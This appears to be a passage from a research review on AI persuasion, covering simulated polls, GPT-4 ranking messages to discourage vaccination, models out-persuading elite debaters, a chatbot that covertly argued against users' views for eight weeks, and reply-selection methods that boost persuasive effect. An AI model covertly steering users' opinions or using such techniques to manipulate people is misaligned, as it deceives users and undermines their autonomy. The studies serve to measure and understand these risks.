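Public consultations have purposes that even a perfect simulated poll couldn't serve. A council that consults residents about a bus route may learn that people in wheelchairs can't reach one of the stops. If nobody has written this down, a simulated resident is unlikely to mention it. Consultation also lets people influence the decision, and they would lose that chance if a simulation replaced it, even if the model predicted their views correctly.

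### Using predictions to cause harm

A model that can predict which message will encourage vaccination can also help someone find one that will discourage it. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this misuse with GPT-4.

GPT-4 exaggerates effect sizes, but this does little to prevent misuse, because someone choosing the most harmful post only needs the right ranking. Its lower accuracy on sets of similar messages is more of an obstacle. Safeguards are also hard to design, because it is hard to tell from the request whether its purpose is harmful. A health agency might make the same request to decide which rumours to answer first.

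### Persuading people in conversation

A model can also persuade people itself. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it by text with a model or a human persuader. The elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The table compares how much agreement changed after these discussions and after a non-political chat.

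| Persuader | Increase in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| Language models | About 13 points |

In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

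The models' advantage seems to come mainly from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters, and their factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so people's own judgement offers little protection against false claims.

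Most of the effect fades. Among people who answered again, typically ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

People in these experiments were paid to discuss politics, which is rare in everyday chatbot use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, it covertly argued against some users' views of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open argument with another group. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved by 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, and the 1-point change could be due to chance.

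This is partly because 40% of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never saw it mention basic income. But even among people who did receive its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing remark seems much less persuasive than a full discussion. Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company could train a model to argue harder, but users would then be more likely to notice.

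### Does persuasion require understanding?

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to test whether a good persuader needs to understand the other person. The persuader must get another player to choose one of three proposals by revealing some facts and holding back others. The right facts depend on what the player already knows and wants, so a good persuader asks about these before revealing anything.

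The first opponent was a program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3 won 6% of these games, no better than chance, while people won 29%. o3 won 65% when the researchers showed it the program's information and goals. The model could use these details but was bad at finding them out.

People then replaced the program, each playing someone with assigned preferences. Even without being shown what these players knew or wanted, o3 won 51% of the games, compared with 34% for human persuaders. That difference could be due to chance, and the researchers excluded about half of the completed games because players hadn't followed their assigned preferences at the start. Still, o3 did far better against people than against the program, which suggests it can persuade people without working out what they know and want.

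Studies mostly find that personalising messages makes them only slightly more persuasive, if at all. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), which had 76,977 participants, giving models information about the person added only 0.43 points to their persuasive effect. Telling them to use facts and evidence added about 2.3 points compared with telling them just to be persuasive. Argyle et al. (2025) found little evidence that tailored messages worked much better than a single generic one. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

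Prediction can still make a model more persuasive. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models and about 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. It raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model that scores poorly at predicting people may therefore still be able to persuade them.
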